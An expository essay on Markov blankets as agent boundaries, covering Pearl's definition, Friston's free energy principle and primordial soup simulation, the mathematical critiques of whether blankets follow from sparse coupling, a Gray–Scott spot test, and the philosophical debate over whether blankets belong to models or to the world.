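# Markov blankets as agent boundaries: Friston's formalism and its critics

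## From a statistical tool to the boundary of a living system, 1988 to 2019

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, so that once the blanket's values are known, the variables on one side carry no further information about those on the other. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the idea in 1988 as an aid to calculating with probabilities. About twenty-five years later Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, gave it a much larger role in his free energy principle. The principle holds that any system that persists has such a blanket between itself and its surroundings, and that the states inside the blanket behave as if they were inferring what lies outside. A cell membrane would be a Markov blanket, and so would an animal's sense organs and muscles. If Friston is right, the boundary between an agent and its environment can be determined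 mathematically.

Mathematicians have since disputed whether the blanket follows from the physics, and philosophers have questioned whether a feature of a statistical model can be a boundary in the world. Since 2022, some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, have tried to adapt the blanket to mark out what an AI should leave alone. All three groups use the same few pieces of mathematics.

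### The burglar alarm

Two variables, x and y, are conditionally independent given a third, z, if, once z is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. In symbols, p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z).

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) slightly extends Pearl's textbook example of a burglar alarm. The alarm can be set off by a power surge or by movement in the house, which a burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have agreed to phone if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it hasn't rung. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect produces a Bayesian network, a graph without loops in which each variable depends directly only on its parents, the variables whose arrows lead into it.

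The Markov blanket of a variable in such a network consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The movement's parents are the burglar and the cat, its only child is the alarm, and the alarm's other parent is the power surge. Someone who knows those four things learns nothing more about the movement from the phone calls or from John's tinnitus. The blanket of John's call contains only the alarm and the tinnitus.

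The first of these blankets must include the power surge, even though surges and movement are independent, because both can set off the alarm. Suppose that each occurs on one night in ten, and that the alarm rings whenever either occurs and never otherwise. It then rings on 19 nights in a hundred, and on a night when it rings the chance of movement is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. If the homeowner then learns that there was no surge, the chance of movement rises to 100%, and if there was a surge, it falls back to 10%. The alarm is a collider, a variable with two causes, and learning its value makes those causes dependent. A blanket that contained the alarm but not the surge would therefore leave movement dependent on a variable outside it. This matters for living things because influences from two sides meet at their boundaries.

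### Variational free energy

The other ingredient comes from approximate Bayesian inference. To work out the probability of a hidden cause from an observation, Bayes' rule requires the overall probability of the observation, and that means summing over every possible hidden cause. For most realistic problems the sum is out of reach. Variational inference replaces it with a search: start from a trial distribution q over the hidden causes and adjust it to make one quantity, the variational free energy, as small as possible. With Friston's labels, where the hidden causes are "external" states and the observations are states of the blanket, it is

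F = KL( q(external) || p(external | blanket) ) − ln p(blanket)

The distribution q is the current guess about the outside, and p(external | blanket) is the correct answer given by Bayes' rule. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The last term, −ln p(blanket), is the surprisal, which is large when the blanket is in an improbable state. Because the divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprisal, which is why free energy is called an upper bound on surprisal.

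In the alarm example, the movement is hidden and the alarm is the observation. The surprisal of a ringing alarm is −ln 0.19, about 1.66. If a homeowner hears it and still puts the chance of movement at 10%, when the correct figure is 53%, the error adds a divergence of 0.41, for a free energy of 2.07. Correcting the belief lowers the free energy to 1.66, its minimum.

The quantity is useful in practice because its formula can be rearranged to remove the answer that was too hard to compute. It becomes the average, under q, of ln q(external) − ln p(external, blanket), which can be computed from just the guess and a model of how causes and observations occur together.

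A system can lower its free energy in two ways, which Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, match to perception and action. Perception changes the guess to fit the evidence better, which can reduce only the divergence. Action changes the blanket itself, as when an organism moves away from a fire, and can lower the surprisal.

### Friston's argument, step by step

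Friston had earlier argued that living things must minimise free energy because they would otherwise disperse. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he reversed the argument, claiming that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) gives the mathematics more fully, and the steps below mostly follow that version.

Friston's formalism divides the world into four kinds of states. Internal states are inside the system, and external states are in its environment. Between them lies the blanket, which consists of sensory states, which external states influence but internal states do not, and active states, which internal states influence but external states do not. Internal and external states affect each other only through the blanket, in a loop. Friston suggests that in a cell, the surface could play the sensory part and the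 protein filaments beneath it the active part.

Friston first assumes that the system persists. He describes its states x with a Langevin equation, dx/dt = f(x) + ω, in which f is the regular flow and ω stands for random fluctuations. Persistence then means that the system has a steady-state density, a probability distribution over its states that no longer changes with time. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, need this density because they want to define a thing by its probability distribution, and if the distribution kept changing, the thing might exist for only an instant. For organisms the assumption is an idealisation, as Friston conceded in 2013 when he wrote that real systems have this kind of stability only over a limited timescale.

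From a steady-state density something does follow by standard mathematics. The flow can take the form

f = (Q − Γ) ∇(−ln p(x))

where Γ reflects the size of the fluctuations and Q describes circulation. (The 2022 version adds a correction for cases in which the circulation varies from place to place.) The Γ part runs downhill on surprisal, towards the states the system most often occupies. The Q part goes round and round at a constant level of probability. Think of a body temperature that fluctuates around 37 °C: random disturbances spread it out, and if the spread stays constant, then the regular part of the motion has to be pulling it back. So "systems at steady state reduce surprisal" is a derived result, though a fairly thin one. It restates the fact that the distribution holds its shape.

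The next step is the blanket condition, which says that internal and external states are conditionally independent given the sensory and active states. Friston's basis for this step has changed. In 2013 he presented it as a consequence of physics. If forces act only over short distances, he argued, then remote parts of a system cannot influence each other directly, and whatever lies between them must form a blanket. In 2019 he wrote instead that for something to exist it must have states that are statistically separable from everything else, which is closer to a definition. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021) states explicitly that the definition is a stipulation. A stipulation needs no proof, but someone must still show that cells and animals satisfy it. Whether short-range or sparse coupling is enough for that later became the central question in the mathematical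 dispute.

A Markov blanket makes internal and external states independent given the blanket, but inference also requires a connection between them, which the synchronisation map provides. Each blanket state has an average internal state and an average external state (Friston's 2019 derivation uses the most likely states instead), and the map is a smooth function that gives the average external state from the average internal one. Kirchhoff and colleagues illustrate this with two pendulum clocks that hang from one movable beam and fall into step. The clocks are independent given the beam's motion, yet someone watching one clock could tell what the other was doing.

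Friston argued that the map from internal to external states must exist because each blanket state has one most likely internal state and one most likely external state. But if two blanket states share a most likely internal state and have different most likely external states, no function takes internal states to external ones. The map is better counted as a further assumption, and Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, lists it as one, alongside the steady-state density and the blanket.

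The remaining step is to interpret internal states as beliefs. Friston treats each internal state as representing a bell curve, q, over external states, centred on the point to which the synchronisation map sends that internal state. He assumes that surprisal is roughly quadratic near its minimum, which fixes the width of the curve. He can then derive that the most likely internal and active states move down the gradient of variational free energy. The 2019 monograph also contains a shorter route, in which he instead defines q as the correct distribution p(external | blanket). The divergence between the two is then zero by definition, so free energy equals surprisal, and the descent of free energy is the same as the descent of surprisal from the opening step.

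Friston therefore keeps saying that internal states behave "as if" they were making inferences. He grants that they do not represent the model they are said to use, and that they never weigh one hypothesis against another, which is a large part of what a statistician does. Internal states track external states only on average, so an observer has to average over many occasions to see the tracking. In 2013 he called the resulting self-maintenance "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests". Friston and colleagues add that the free energy principle, taken as mathematics, cannot be falsified, like the principle of least action in physics. They hold that a scientist has a falsifiable theory only after committing to a specific model of a specific organism. The argument therefore establishes that, under its assumptions, an observer may describe a cell's average behaviour in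 terms of belief without contradiction, but not that the cell has beliefs in the sense that a person does.

### The primordial soup

The 2013 paper also contains an influential simulation, which Friston called a primordial soup and offered as a proof of principle that blankets emerge on their own.

The soup contains 128 particles that represent large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity, and three "electrochemical" states that follow the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic motion. Particles within one unit of distance influence each other's electrochemical states through a local average. They also exert mechanical (Newtonian) forces on each other, with a strong repulsion at close range and a weaker attraction between particles whose electrochemical states agree. Viscosity slows the motion, and a pull towards the centre keeps the soup together. Friston also chose a third of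 the particles at random and made them "closed", meaning that they respond to their neighbours but have no electrochemical effect on them.

He ran the soup for 2,048 simulated seconds. The particles fly apart, fall back and, after about 1,000 seconds, settle into a restless cluster. Friston then turned the cluster into an influence graph, whose arrows show which variable directly affects the rate of change of which. Unlike a Bayesian network, such a graph may contain loops. He wrote it down as a matrix A, with an entry wherever two particles had come within range of each other at least once in the last 256 seconds, and with empty columns for the closed particles. From this he built

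B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

which marks the children, the parents and the children's other parents of every particle, in keeping with Pearl's recipe. The leading eigenvector of B ranks the particles by how densely they interconnect. Friston declared the top eight to be internal, used B to trace their blanket, and counted the rest as external. Blanket particles that some external particle influences became the sensory ones, and the others became the active ones.

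The result looks much like a cell, with eight particles in the middle, active particles around them and sensory particles facing outwards. Bruineberg and colleagues, who reconstructed the soup from Friston's code, did not find this surprising, because the blanket consists of particles that came within range of the eight or share a neighbour with them. When all coupling is short-range, those particles will surround the eight in space whether or not the eight form a meaningful unit.

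Friston then ran two tests. In the first, he used the electrochemical activity of the eight internal particles to predict the motion of each of the 82 external ones, and compared the results with a control in which he reversed the external motion in time. Five external particles had higher scores than the best in the control, and he put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. In the second, he closed the active, sensory or internal particles in turn. Each time the structure broke up within 512 seconds, while the intact structure held together.

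Both results are real, but they are only weak evidence for a blanket. The prediction test shows that inside and outside are statistically dependent, as one would expect of parts of a single jostling cluster. A blanket requires that this dependence vanish once the blanket's states are given, which Friston inferred from the graph without measuring it. In the damage test, cutting the electrochemical links probably weakens the force that holds the cluster together, whether or not there is a blanket, because the attraction between particles depends on their electrochemical agreement.

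The picture also depended on several choices, including the use of eight internal particles. Nothing in the equations requires that number, and choosing five or twenty would have produced a different "organism" with a different boundary from the same soup. Friston acknowledged that a system can have many blankets and conjectured that the biologically interesting one has the lowest entropy, meaning that its states vary least. But he did not use that criterion to pick the eight.

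Another choice is the threshold for coupling. A single encounter in 256 seconds counts as a link, the same as constant contact. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that a different threshold would produce a very different matrix, and the blanket is derived directly from the matrix.

They also ask why the matrix records only electrochemical influence and ignores the Newtonian forces. Friston partly answers this in his paper by pointing out that both kinds of influence depend on proximity, so one matrix can serve for both. That seems fair for the open particles, but the closed particles still push and pull their neighbours, even though the matrix shows them as having no influence.

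This omission matters more than it might seem to. Distance is mutual, so if every particle were open, every arrow in the graph would have a partner running the other way. The only one-way arrows lead into closed particles. An active particle can therefore act directly on an external one, without an arrow coming back, only if the external particle is one of those Friston closed. Even then, the external particle exerts a mechanical force back, which the matrix leaves out. The picture of an agent acting on its world depends on a direct route from active states to the outside. At least in this simulation, that route exists only because Friston closed a third of the particles and left mechanical forces out of the matrix.

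### From cells to every "thing"

In 2013 Friston still thought that some things had no Markov blanket. The surface of a cell could be one, but a candle flame could not have one, because the rush of gas destroys any pattern of interactions almost as soon as it forms. He did ask, however, whether the mathematics implied lifelike behaviour everywhere.

Kirchhoff and colleagues, including Friston, extended the claim in two ways. They described life as blankets within blankets: organelles within cells, cells within organs, organs within animals. They also argued that the boundary of a living system need not coincide with its skin or membrane and may include parts of its surroundings. In addition, they wrote that one can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary "agent" that gathers evidence for its own existence.

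That description also fits the pendulum clocks. The paper addresses this difficulty by separating "mere" active inference, which the clocks perform, from "adaptive" active inference, which requires a model of the future. An animal that cannot swim keeps away from a riverbank because it can, in effect, compare the consequences of different moves, which a pendulum cannot do. The distinction is sensible, but it changes what the blanket contributes. Clocks and animals both have blankets, so an animal is autonomous because of its model of the future, and the blanket only marks the animal's boundary.

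Friston's 2019 monograph moves beyond life and attempts, "in a tongue in cheek way", a theory of every "thing" that one can tell apart from other things. He defines these things recursively. A particle consists of internal states and a blanket. At a larger scale, the internal states drop out, and slow patterns in the blanket's states become the states of a bigger particle, which has its own blanket. Friston's examples run from the solar system down through the Earth, a city and its commuters, a commuter's brain and single cells to molecules. Since each thing is made of the blankets of smaller things, he never has to specify the smallest thing. He presents quantum, statistical and classical mechanics as special cases for particles whose internal states one can ignore, and reserves a "Bayesian mechanics" for those, like brains, whose internal states matter to what they do.

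Friston also reran the soup simulation there. He estimated a synchronisation map directly, by fitting a curve from average internal states to average external motion, and the actual motion stayed almost entirely within the 90% confidence bands. This is better evidence for a map than the 2013 test gave, but it covers only one of 24 patterns of motion, the one that correlated most strongly with the internal states.

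Recent statements of the principle are more guarded. Bert de Vries, an electrical engineer who wants to use the principle to build robots, writes in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) that systems which maintain their integrity "can, under suitable assumptions, be described as if they minimize variational free energy". Friston called the same behaviour "(almost) inevitable" in 2013.

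## Does a separated system have a Markov blanket? The mathematical dispute, 2020 to 2026

Friston identified the Markov blanket in his primordial soup simulation by applying Pearl's rule, which selects parents, children and children's other parents, to an influence graph. The rule always works for a Bayesian network but can fail for an influence graph. Since 2020, Friston's critics and collaborators have argued over how often it fails and how much that matters.

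In the burglar example each variable has a single value for the night, but in an influence graph the variables change over time. The arrows act on rates of change, so a variable's present value depends on every influence it has received so far. The inside and the outside can both still reflect the state the blanket was in a minute ago, which may not be recoverable from the blanket's present value.

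### A chain of three variables

Let η be external, b the blanket and μ internal, with

dη = −η dt + √2 dW₁
db = (2η − b) dt + √2 dW₂
dμ = (2b − μ) dt + √2 dW₃

Each variable decays towards zero and receives its own independent noise (the dW terms). The external state η influences the blanket state b, which influences the internal state μ, and neither η nor μ directly affects the other. In a Bayesian network with the arrows η → b → μ, η and μ would be independent given b.

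Because the equations are linear, the steady-state density is Gaussian, and its variances and covariances are the values at which noise, decay and coupling balance. For η the balance is 2 − 2 Var(η) = 0, so its variance is 1. For η and b it is 2 Var(η) − 2 Cov(η, b) = 0, so their covariance is also 1. The remaining pairs work the same way:

| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 4 |
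| μ | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Conditioning on b removes the part of the covariance between η and μ that b accounts for, which leaves a covariance of 1 − (1 × 4)/3 = −1/3. The remaining variances are 2/3 for η and 11/3 for μ, so the partial correlation is about −0.21, but a Markov blanket requires it to be zero.

The minus sign arises because μ lags behind b. Suppose b is at 0 and η is well above it. Then η is pulling b upwards, so b was probably lower a moment ago, and μ still reflects those lower values. Someone who knows b can therefore improve a guess about μ by looking at η.

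If the influences run both ways, with strength 0.5 between η and b and between b and μ, the partial correlation between η and μ given b is exactly zero. In a Gaussian density, two variables are conditionally independent given all the others when their entry in the inverse covariance matrix is zero. If the coupling is symmetric and the noise is uniform, that inverse is proportional to the coupling matrix with its signs reversed, so variables that are not directly coupled are conditionally independent given the rest. But a symmetric system of this kind is at thermodynamic equilibrium, unlike living things.

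### Two definitions of a blanket

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, noticed that Friston's papers defined a blanket in two ways. His 2013 definition required that no arrows run from external to internal or active states, or from internal to external or sensory states. Later papers defined it by conditional independence in the steady-state density, and the 2019 monograph claimed that this independence follows from the missing arrows.

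Biehl and his coauthors proved that neither condition, the causal boundary or the statistical one, implies the other. Their first counterexample has one variable of each of Friston's four kinds, and all eight permitted arrows have the same strength, −2/3. It has no forbidden arrows, yet the partial correlation between the internal and external variables, given both blanket variables, is about 0.15. The second has weak arrows in all four forbidden places, tuned so that the internal and external variables are exactly independent given the blanket.

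In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr accepted the point as "generally true". They wrote that the principle applies only to systems that meet both conditions, and acknowledged that the early papers had not made this explicit. They added in a footnote that the usual rules about parents and children cannot be applied directly to dynamical coupling. Friston had applied them that way in the soup, so the footnote removes the reason for thinking that the particles he traced were a blanket.

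The reply narrows the principle so that the counterexample no longer applies. To specify which systems meet both conditions, Friston and his coauthors used the circulation Q, the part of the flow that moves along paths of constant probability. In their "canonical" form, circulation may link external with sensory states, as when an eardrum vibrates with the air, and internal with active states, as in the rhythm of breathing. It may not link external or sensory states with internal or active ones.

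An even stricter version allows no circulation between any of the four kinds of states. They then form a line, in the order external, sensory, active, internal, a result Biehl and colleagues derived for a closely related set of assumptions. Sensory states no longer influence internal states directly, and active states no longer influence external states directly. Friston and his coauthors thought this arrangement might be common where coupling is short-range. It is a strange picture of an agent, because a muscle could move the world only through the sense organs.

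The critique also covered the step from blanket to inference. In the 2013 version, the internal states themselves encode beliefs about the outside, and Biehl and his coauthors gave counterexamples to the lemma behind that claim. Later versions avoid the counterexamples by using the most likely internal state for each blanket state instead. But this most likely state is a function of the blanket state, so it cannot contain more information about the outside than the blanket does. It is then unclear why the beliefs should be attributed to the internal states.

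### How special the system has to be

A counterexample shows that blankets can fail, but failures might still be rare. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined this possibility for weakly coupled linear systems, which they regarded as the easiest case for the theory. They wrote the inverse covariance as a series in the coupling strength and looked at the entries that link internal and external states.

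To first order those entries are zero, so a very weakly coupled system nearly has a blanket. The second-order term is generally not zero when the same blanket variable directly affects both the inside and the outside, as Friston's general scheme allows, although its parts can cancel for particular values of the couplings. The term also vanishes in a one-way loop, where the outside drives the senses, the senses drive the inside, the inside drives action and action drives the outside. With stronger coupling, even these loops generally lose their blanket, while systems with perfectly symmetric coupling keep theirs.

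The requirement on circulation is harder to meet. Every influence between the four kinds of states has to be symmetric to remove circulation between them, so the environment must respond to the organism as the organism responds to it. Aguilera and colleagues concluded that the assumptions hold only in a very narrow range of parameters, and that the required symmetry is very unusual in living systems. They derived this for linear equations and expected the assumptions to hold even less often for nonlinear ones, but did not prove that.

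Aguilera's group had a further objection, which would stand even if every system had a blanket. Friston's derivation uses the average flow, which is the average rate of change over all the occasions on which the blanket is in a given state. That differs from the rate at which the average state changes along an actual trajectory, because the averaging ignores how the system got there. In simulations with couplings of ±0.1, a trajectory that followed the average flow drifted like a random walk, while the true one did not. Friston and his coauthors had already retreated to saying that the inference appears only "on average". Aguilera's group compared this to saying that a population maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do next.

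In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) discussed the ambiguity behind this objection but argued that the critics had misread how surprisal and free energy behave near their minima. Others close to Friston addressed the blanket itself in their replies.

### Sparse and approximate blankets

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agreed that missing arrows do not guarantee a blanket in general, and derived the exact condition under which they do. For a linear system the matrix of arrows J, the circulation Q, the noise Γ and the inverse covariance H obey

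J = (Q − Γ)H

If no arrow leads from the inside μ to the outside η, the two are conditionally independent exactly when

Σ Q(η, i) H(i, μ) = 0

where the sum runs over every variable i except η. In the chain of three variables the sum is 3/7 − 2/7 = 1/7, so the blanket fails. In the symmetric version there is no circulation, and every term is zero.

Heins and Da Costa then argued that the condition may be easy to meet in large systems. If each variable interacts with only a few neighbours, most entries of Q and H are zero, and two long lists of mostly zeros seldom have non-zero entries in the same places. The sum would then be zero with high probability. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that H is mostly zeros. A zero in H already means that two variables are conditionally independent given the rest, so the argument assumes much of what a critic wants shown. Heins and Da Costa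 acknowledge that the result depends on what one assumes about real systems, and they leave checking realistic models to future work.

A strict blanket also requires the sum to vanish for every pair of internal and external variables. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov blankets in high-dimensional, sparsely-coupled random dynamical systems*, considers this condition too strict, and also undesirable, since organisms eat and excrete. He adds the sums for all the pairs into a "blanket index". A weak blanket requires only that this index be small, at some timescale, for the variables one wants to measure. He argues that as the number of variables grows, the probability that a system in his class has a weak blanket approaches one.

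The three-variable chain lends approximate blankets some support. When both couplings fall from 2 to 1, the partial correlation shrinks from −0.21 to about −0.04, and at 0.1 it is negligible. But the ordinary correlation between inside and outside shrinks too, so the inside tracks the outside less closely. A theory of agents needs systems that have both strong tracking and a good blanket, and a theorem about random systems with many variables doesn't establish that cells or animals are such systems. "Small" also has no fixed threshold, which makes the claim that a system has a weak blanket hard to refute.

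Some later work takes the blanket as a modelling assumption. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm that summarises a complicated system with a few hidden variables and assigns each part of the system to the inside, the outside or the blanket. The labels can change over time, so the method can follow a moving boundary, such as a travelling wave. This is useful for describing data, but the algorithm assumes that the hidden variables have blanket structure, the existence of which is in dispute.

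### The remembered phone number

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, think it is a mistake to require the inside and outside of a system to be independent given only the present state of its senses and muscles, as the usual condition does. If you have memorised a phone number, the number is both in your head and out in the world, so the inside and the outside share information. The present state of your eyes and muscles doesn't contain the number, so conditioning on that state can't make the two independent. Any creature with a memory will store many such facts.

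The moment when you read the number accounts for the shared information. Virgo and colleagues therefore propose conditioning on the whole history of the sensory and active states, and they argue that this makes inside and outside independent under mild assumptions. In the three-variable chain, for example, once the entire past of b is known, μ depends only on its own noise, so η adds no information about μ and the partial correlation falls to zero.

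This restores much of Friston's original intuition. If external states directly influence only sensory states, internal states directly influence only active ones, and the noise terms and initial states are independent, then the absence of arrows between internal and external states does imply that they are conditionally independent given the blanket's history. The division into sensory and active states is essential. In the symmetric version of the chain, internal and external states both influence the same variable b, which makes b a collider. Conditioning on b's whole past leaves a partial correlation of about −0.05, although conditioning on its present value alone gives exactly zero. A system can therefore have a blanket over histories without having one over present states, or the reverse.

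Friston's later formulation only partly replaces present states with histories. Heins and Da Costa, who were also coauthors of the 2022 restatement by Friston and colleagues, describe the canonical loop in terms of paths, or whole trajectories, where the internal trajectory has no direct effect on the sensory one, nor the external trajectory on the active one. But the requirements Pearson takes from the published version of that restatement still include conditional independence in the steady-state density. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) likewise treats the steady-state condition as the "traditional" one and sets paths aside. Paths thus help to define which states influence which, but the blanket that supports the inference is still a set of present states. Replacing it with a history would mean reworking the synchronisation map, which depends on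 the blanket's present state.

### Self-replicating spots

Nearly all of this argument concerned equations chosen because they were solvable. In October 2026 Pearson measured the dependence directly in a simulation of the Gray–Scott model, which looks more like life. In this model two chemicals diffuse and react. A substrate flows in steadily, and an activator consumes it to make more of itself. Pearson had shown in 1993 that the activator gathers into spots that grow, stretch and divide. In the crowded regime he used for the test, the spots also compete for substrate and die.

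He collected 96,315 snapshots of individual spots from one long run. For each, he recorded the average activator concentration in the spot's core as the internal state and in a ring just outside its boundary as the external state. His main candidate for the blanket was the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the boundary. He measured dependence by conditional mutual information, in nats, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another when a third is already known. It is zero exactly when the two are conditionally independent. For comparison, η and μ in the three-variable chain share 0.059 nats, and 0.023 once b is known.

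With nothing held fixed, the core and the ring shared 0.075 nats of information. Conditioning on the flux raised this to 0.130, an increase of 73%. Pearson attributes the increase to the flux being a collider. It depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so knowing the flux and the inside tells you something about the outside. He then conditioned instead on the concentrations of the two chemicals at the boundary, which are states rather than effects of both sides. The shared information fell to 0.061 nats, about a fifth less than with nothing held fixed. He judges neither candidate good enough to count even as an approximate blanket.

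The failure with flux persisted when he drew the spots' outlines by another method, and a separate set of 1,000 runs gave a similar figure of 0.147 nats. A test for simple correlation favored the blanket more, as flux removed about 38% of the shared variance, but such a test can miss nonlinear dependence.

Pearson states several limits. The core and ring averages are coarse summaries of the full inside and outside. For a fixed outline, this does not weaken the positive finding, since averaging can lose shared information but cannot create it. The coarseness of the blanket variable is a more serious limit, because a detailed profile of concentrations around the boundary might screen better than the summaries he used. He also tested only a single instant, so his results do not test the proposal of Virgo and colleagues. His equations are deterministic, whereas Friston's construction assumes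 random fluctuations.

Pearson did find something that screens the core from the outside. He conditioned on both the flux and summaries of a band of the surrounding chemicals, then measured the dependence between the core and the region beyond the band. The figures without a band differ from 0.130 because he measured the outside differently here. As a control, he repeated the measurement on disks with the same radius as a spot, about 21 pixels, placed in the gaps between spots.

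| Dependence (nats) | No band | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The negative values are estimation noise. A band about one radius thick makes the inside of a spot independent of what lies beyond, much as one would expect from Friston's argument from short-range forces. But the empty disks, which contain no organism, also have such a band, and theirs can be thinner. This screening comes from diffusion, which weakens any influence over distance. The only part of the pattern that Pearson credits to the spots themselves is the extra 8 pixels or so over which they depend on their surroundings.

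## Is the blanket in the model or in the world? "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" and the replies

Pearson's empty disks had a screening band too, so something like a blanket can exist where there is no agent. Bruineberg and colleagues, three philosophers and a researcher in artificial life, had raised a more general version of this problem in a December 2020 preprint. They asked whether a Markov blanket in a model shows where anything in the world begins or ends. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* later published the article with 35 short commentaries, which Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues answered in *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022).

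### Rivers and contour lines

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two things that other authors both call a Markov blanket. A Pearl blanket, the tool from the burglar example, is part of a model and shows the model's user which variables they can ignore. A Friston blanket would be a real boundary between a system and its environment, like a cell membrane. On a map, rivers and mountains stand for things in the landscape, while contour lines are a device of the mapmaker. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Markov blankets began as modelling devices, like contour lines, and that writers on the free energy principle came to treat them as features of the world, like rivers.

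"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" documents the shift with quotations. In a 2018 paper, Micah Allen and Friston wrote that a system's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which is a claim about a description. On the next page they wrote that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". Other authors wrote that a blanket "induces" the independence of inside and outside. But in Pearl's usage that independence defines the blanket, so the blanket can't cause it. Allen seems to have changed his mind. In his commentary he accused much of the field of borrowing mathematical terms without engaging with the mathematics, and cited one of his own papers as an example.

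The two kinds of blanket go with two kinds of research. In "inference with a model", an organism uses a model of its surroundings to infer the causes of its sensations. A neuroscientist might record eye movements and brain activity and ask which of several such models the brain is most likely using. Here, blankets only simplify the calculations. In "inference within a model", the researcher represents the organism and its surroundings together as one network, looks for a blanket in it, and counts whatever is inside the blanket as the agent. Friston's primordial soup is the standard example. Only this second kind of research could show where an agent ends, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that it needs assumptions the mathematics doesn't supply.

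### The doctor's hammer

When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. If the patient kicks on purpose, a motor command from the brain makes the same neurons fire. Bruineberg and colleagues draw this as a Bayesian network. The doctor's intention causes the tap, the patient's intention causes the motor command, and both the tap and the command can make the neurons fire, which moves the leg. Someone else could also move the leg directly by kicking it.

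Suppose the motor command is the patient's internal state. The command and the hammer are both parents of the spinal signal, which makes the signal a collider. The blanket must therefore include the hammer, just as it had to include the power surge in the burglar example. Under Friston's labelling rule, the hammer even becomes one of the patient's sensory states.

Other choices of internal state don't remove the problem:

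| Internal | Blanket | External |
|---|---|---|
| Motor command | Patient's intention, spinal signal, hammer | Doctor's intention, leg movement, other person's kick |
| Motor command and patient's intention | Spinal signal, hammer | Doctor's intention, leg movement, other person's kick |
| Spinal signal | Hammer, motor command, leg movement, other person's kick | Both intentions |

The last row is the strangest because the patient's own intention is now outside the patient and another person's kick counts as one of the patient's active states.

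If we excluded the hammer from the blanket by stipulation, the blanket would no longer make the inside independent of the outside, which was the reason for using one.

Casper Hesp, a collaborator of Friston's, objected that the example ignores time. He argued that if influences are local and neighbouring parts change at different speeds, anything that shares a child with a variable is also one of its parents, so an object like the hammer would not end up in the blanket. The published reply was that Friston defines his blanket at a single moment, so the example does too. The example is a strong objection to the rule of parents, children and children's other parents, which Friston used on the soup. It is less damaging to his later definition, which doesn't depend on that rule, although colliders cause trouble there too, as they did for Pearson's flux.

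### Choosing the model

An obvious remedy is to add detail to the network. The hammer affects the spinal neurons only indirectly, by stretching a muscle, which sends a signal along a sensory nerve. If the network includes that nerve signal, the signal replaces the hammer in the blanket, the hammer becomes external, and the boundary falls roughly where a biologist would put it.

But the modeller can keep adding variables. If the model includes the chemical that carries the signal across the last synapse, the sensory nerve itself counts as outside the patient. The philosopher Michael Anderson had argued in 2017 that there is always a cause closer to the brain than the one a modeller stops at.

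This leads to what Bruineberg and colleagues consider the more substantial objection, that conditional independence is relative to a model. Bayesian modellers usually look for the simplest model that predicts the data well, and the choice depends on their data and their question. A researcher whose brain scanner records only the average activity of small blocks of tissue can't build a model of individual neurons from those recordings. A network that leaves out the neighbours' phone batteries is good enough for judging whether a burglar is in the house, but not for finding out why nobody called. Someone who wants to use a blanket to find the edge of an agent must first justify their choice of model and internal states, and doing so already settles most of the question of where the agent ends.

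"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" makes an important exception for networks that represent how the parts of a system affect one another and that researchers can test by intervening on those parts. Such a network more plausibly describes the system itself, but the evidence for its structure comes from the interventions, not from the blanket.

Friston and his coauthors had already written in 2021 that any coupled system has "a vast number" of possible partitions. In his commentary, Friston agreed that none of them is privileged but denied that this makes them arbitrary, arguing that there are many ways to carve nature at its joints. That is a fair reply to the argument that blankets are unreal because there are many of them. A country's linguistic, climatic and electoral boundaries can all be real. But a theory of agents has to specify which of the many boundaries is the agent's.

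### Three readings of the blanket

Bruineberg and colleagues describe three positions a defender could take. A literalist holds that the world is literally a network of interacting systems, each made of finer networks, so blankets exist in the world for researchers to find. They nickname this view "blanket-oriented ontology", ontology being the study of what exists. This view would let a researcher identify boundaries from the mathematics, but only by assuming from the start that reality has this mathematical structure. Richard Menary and Alexander Gillett add that if blankets are to bound actual minds, a literalist must explain how a mathematical object can have causal powers.

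Realists make the weaker claim that a blanket represents a real boundary, as a blue line on a map represents a river. But they need a principled reason to trust one model's blanket over another's, and the blanket itself can't provide one.

An instrumentalist says only that it is useful to model the world as though it had blankets. This avoids the metaphysics but gives up the claims that drew philosophers to the subject. In a 2019 paper, Maxwell Ramstead, Friston and others called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological" and said they were letting biological systems carve out their own boundaries. Marco Facchin thinks even an instrumentalist who uses blankets as a guide to real boundaries reasons in a circle. A blanket is always the blanket of some chosen variable, so the researcher must have identified the system before looking for its blanket.

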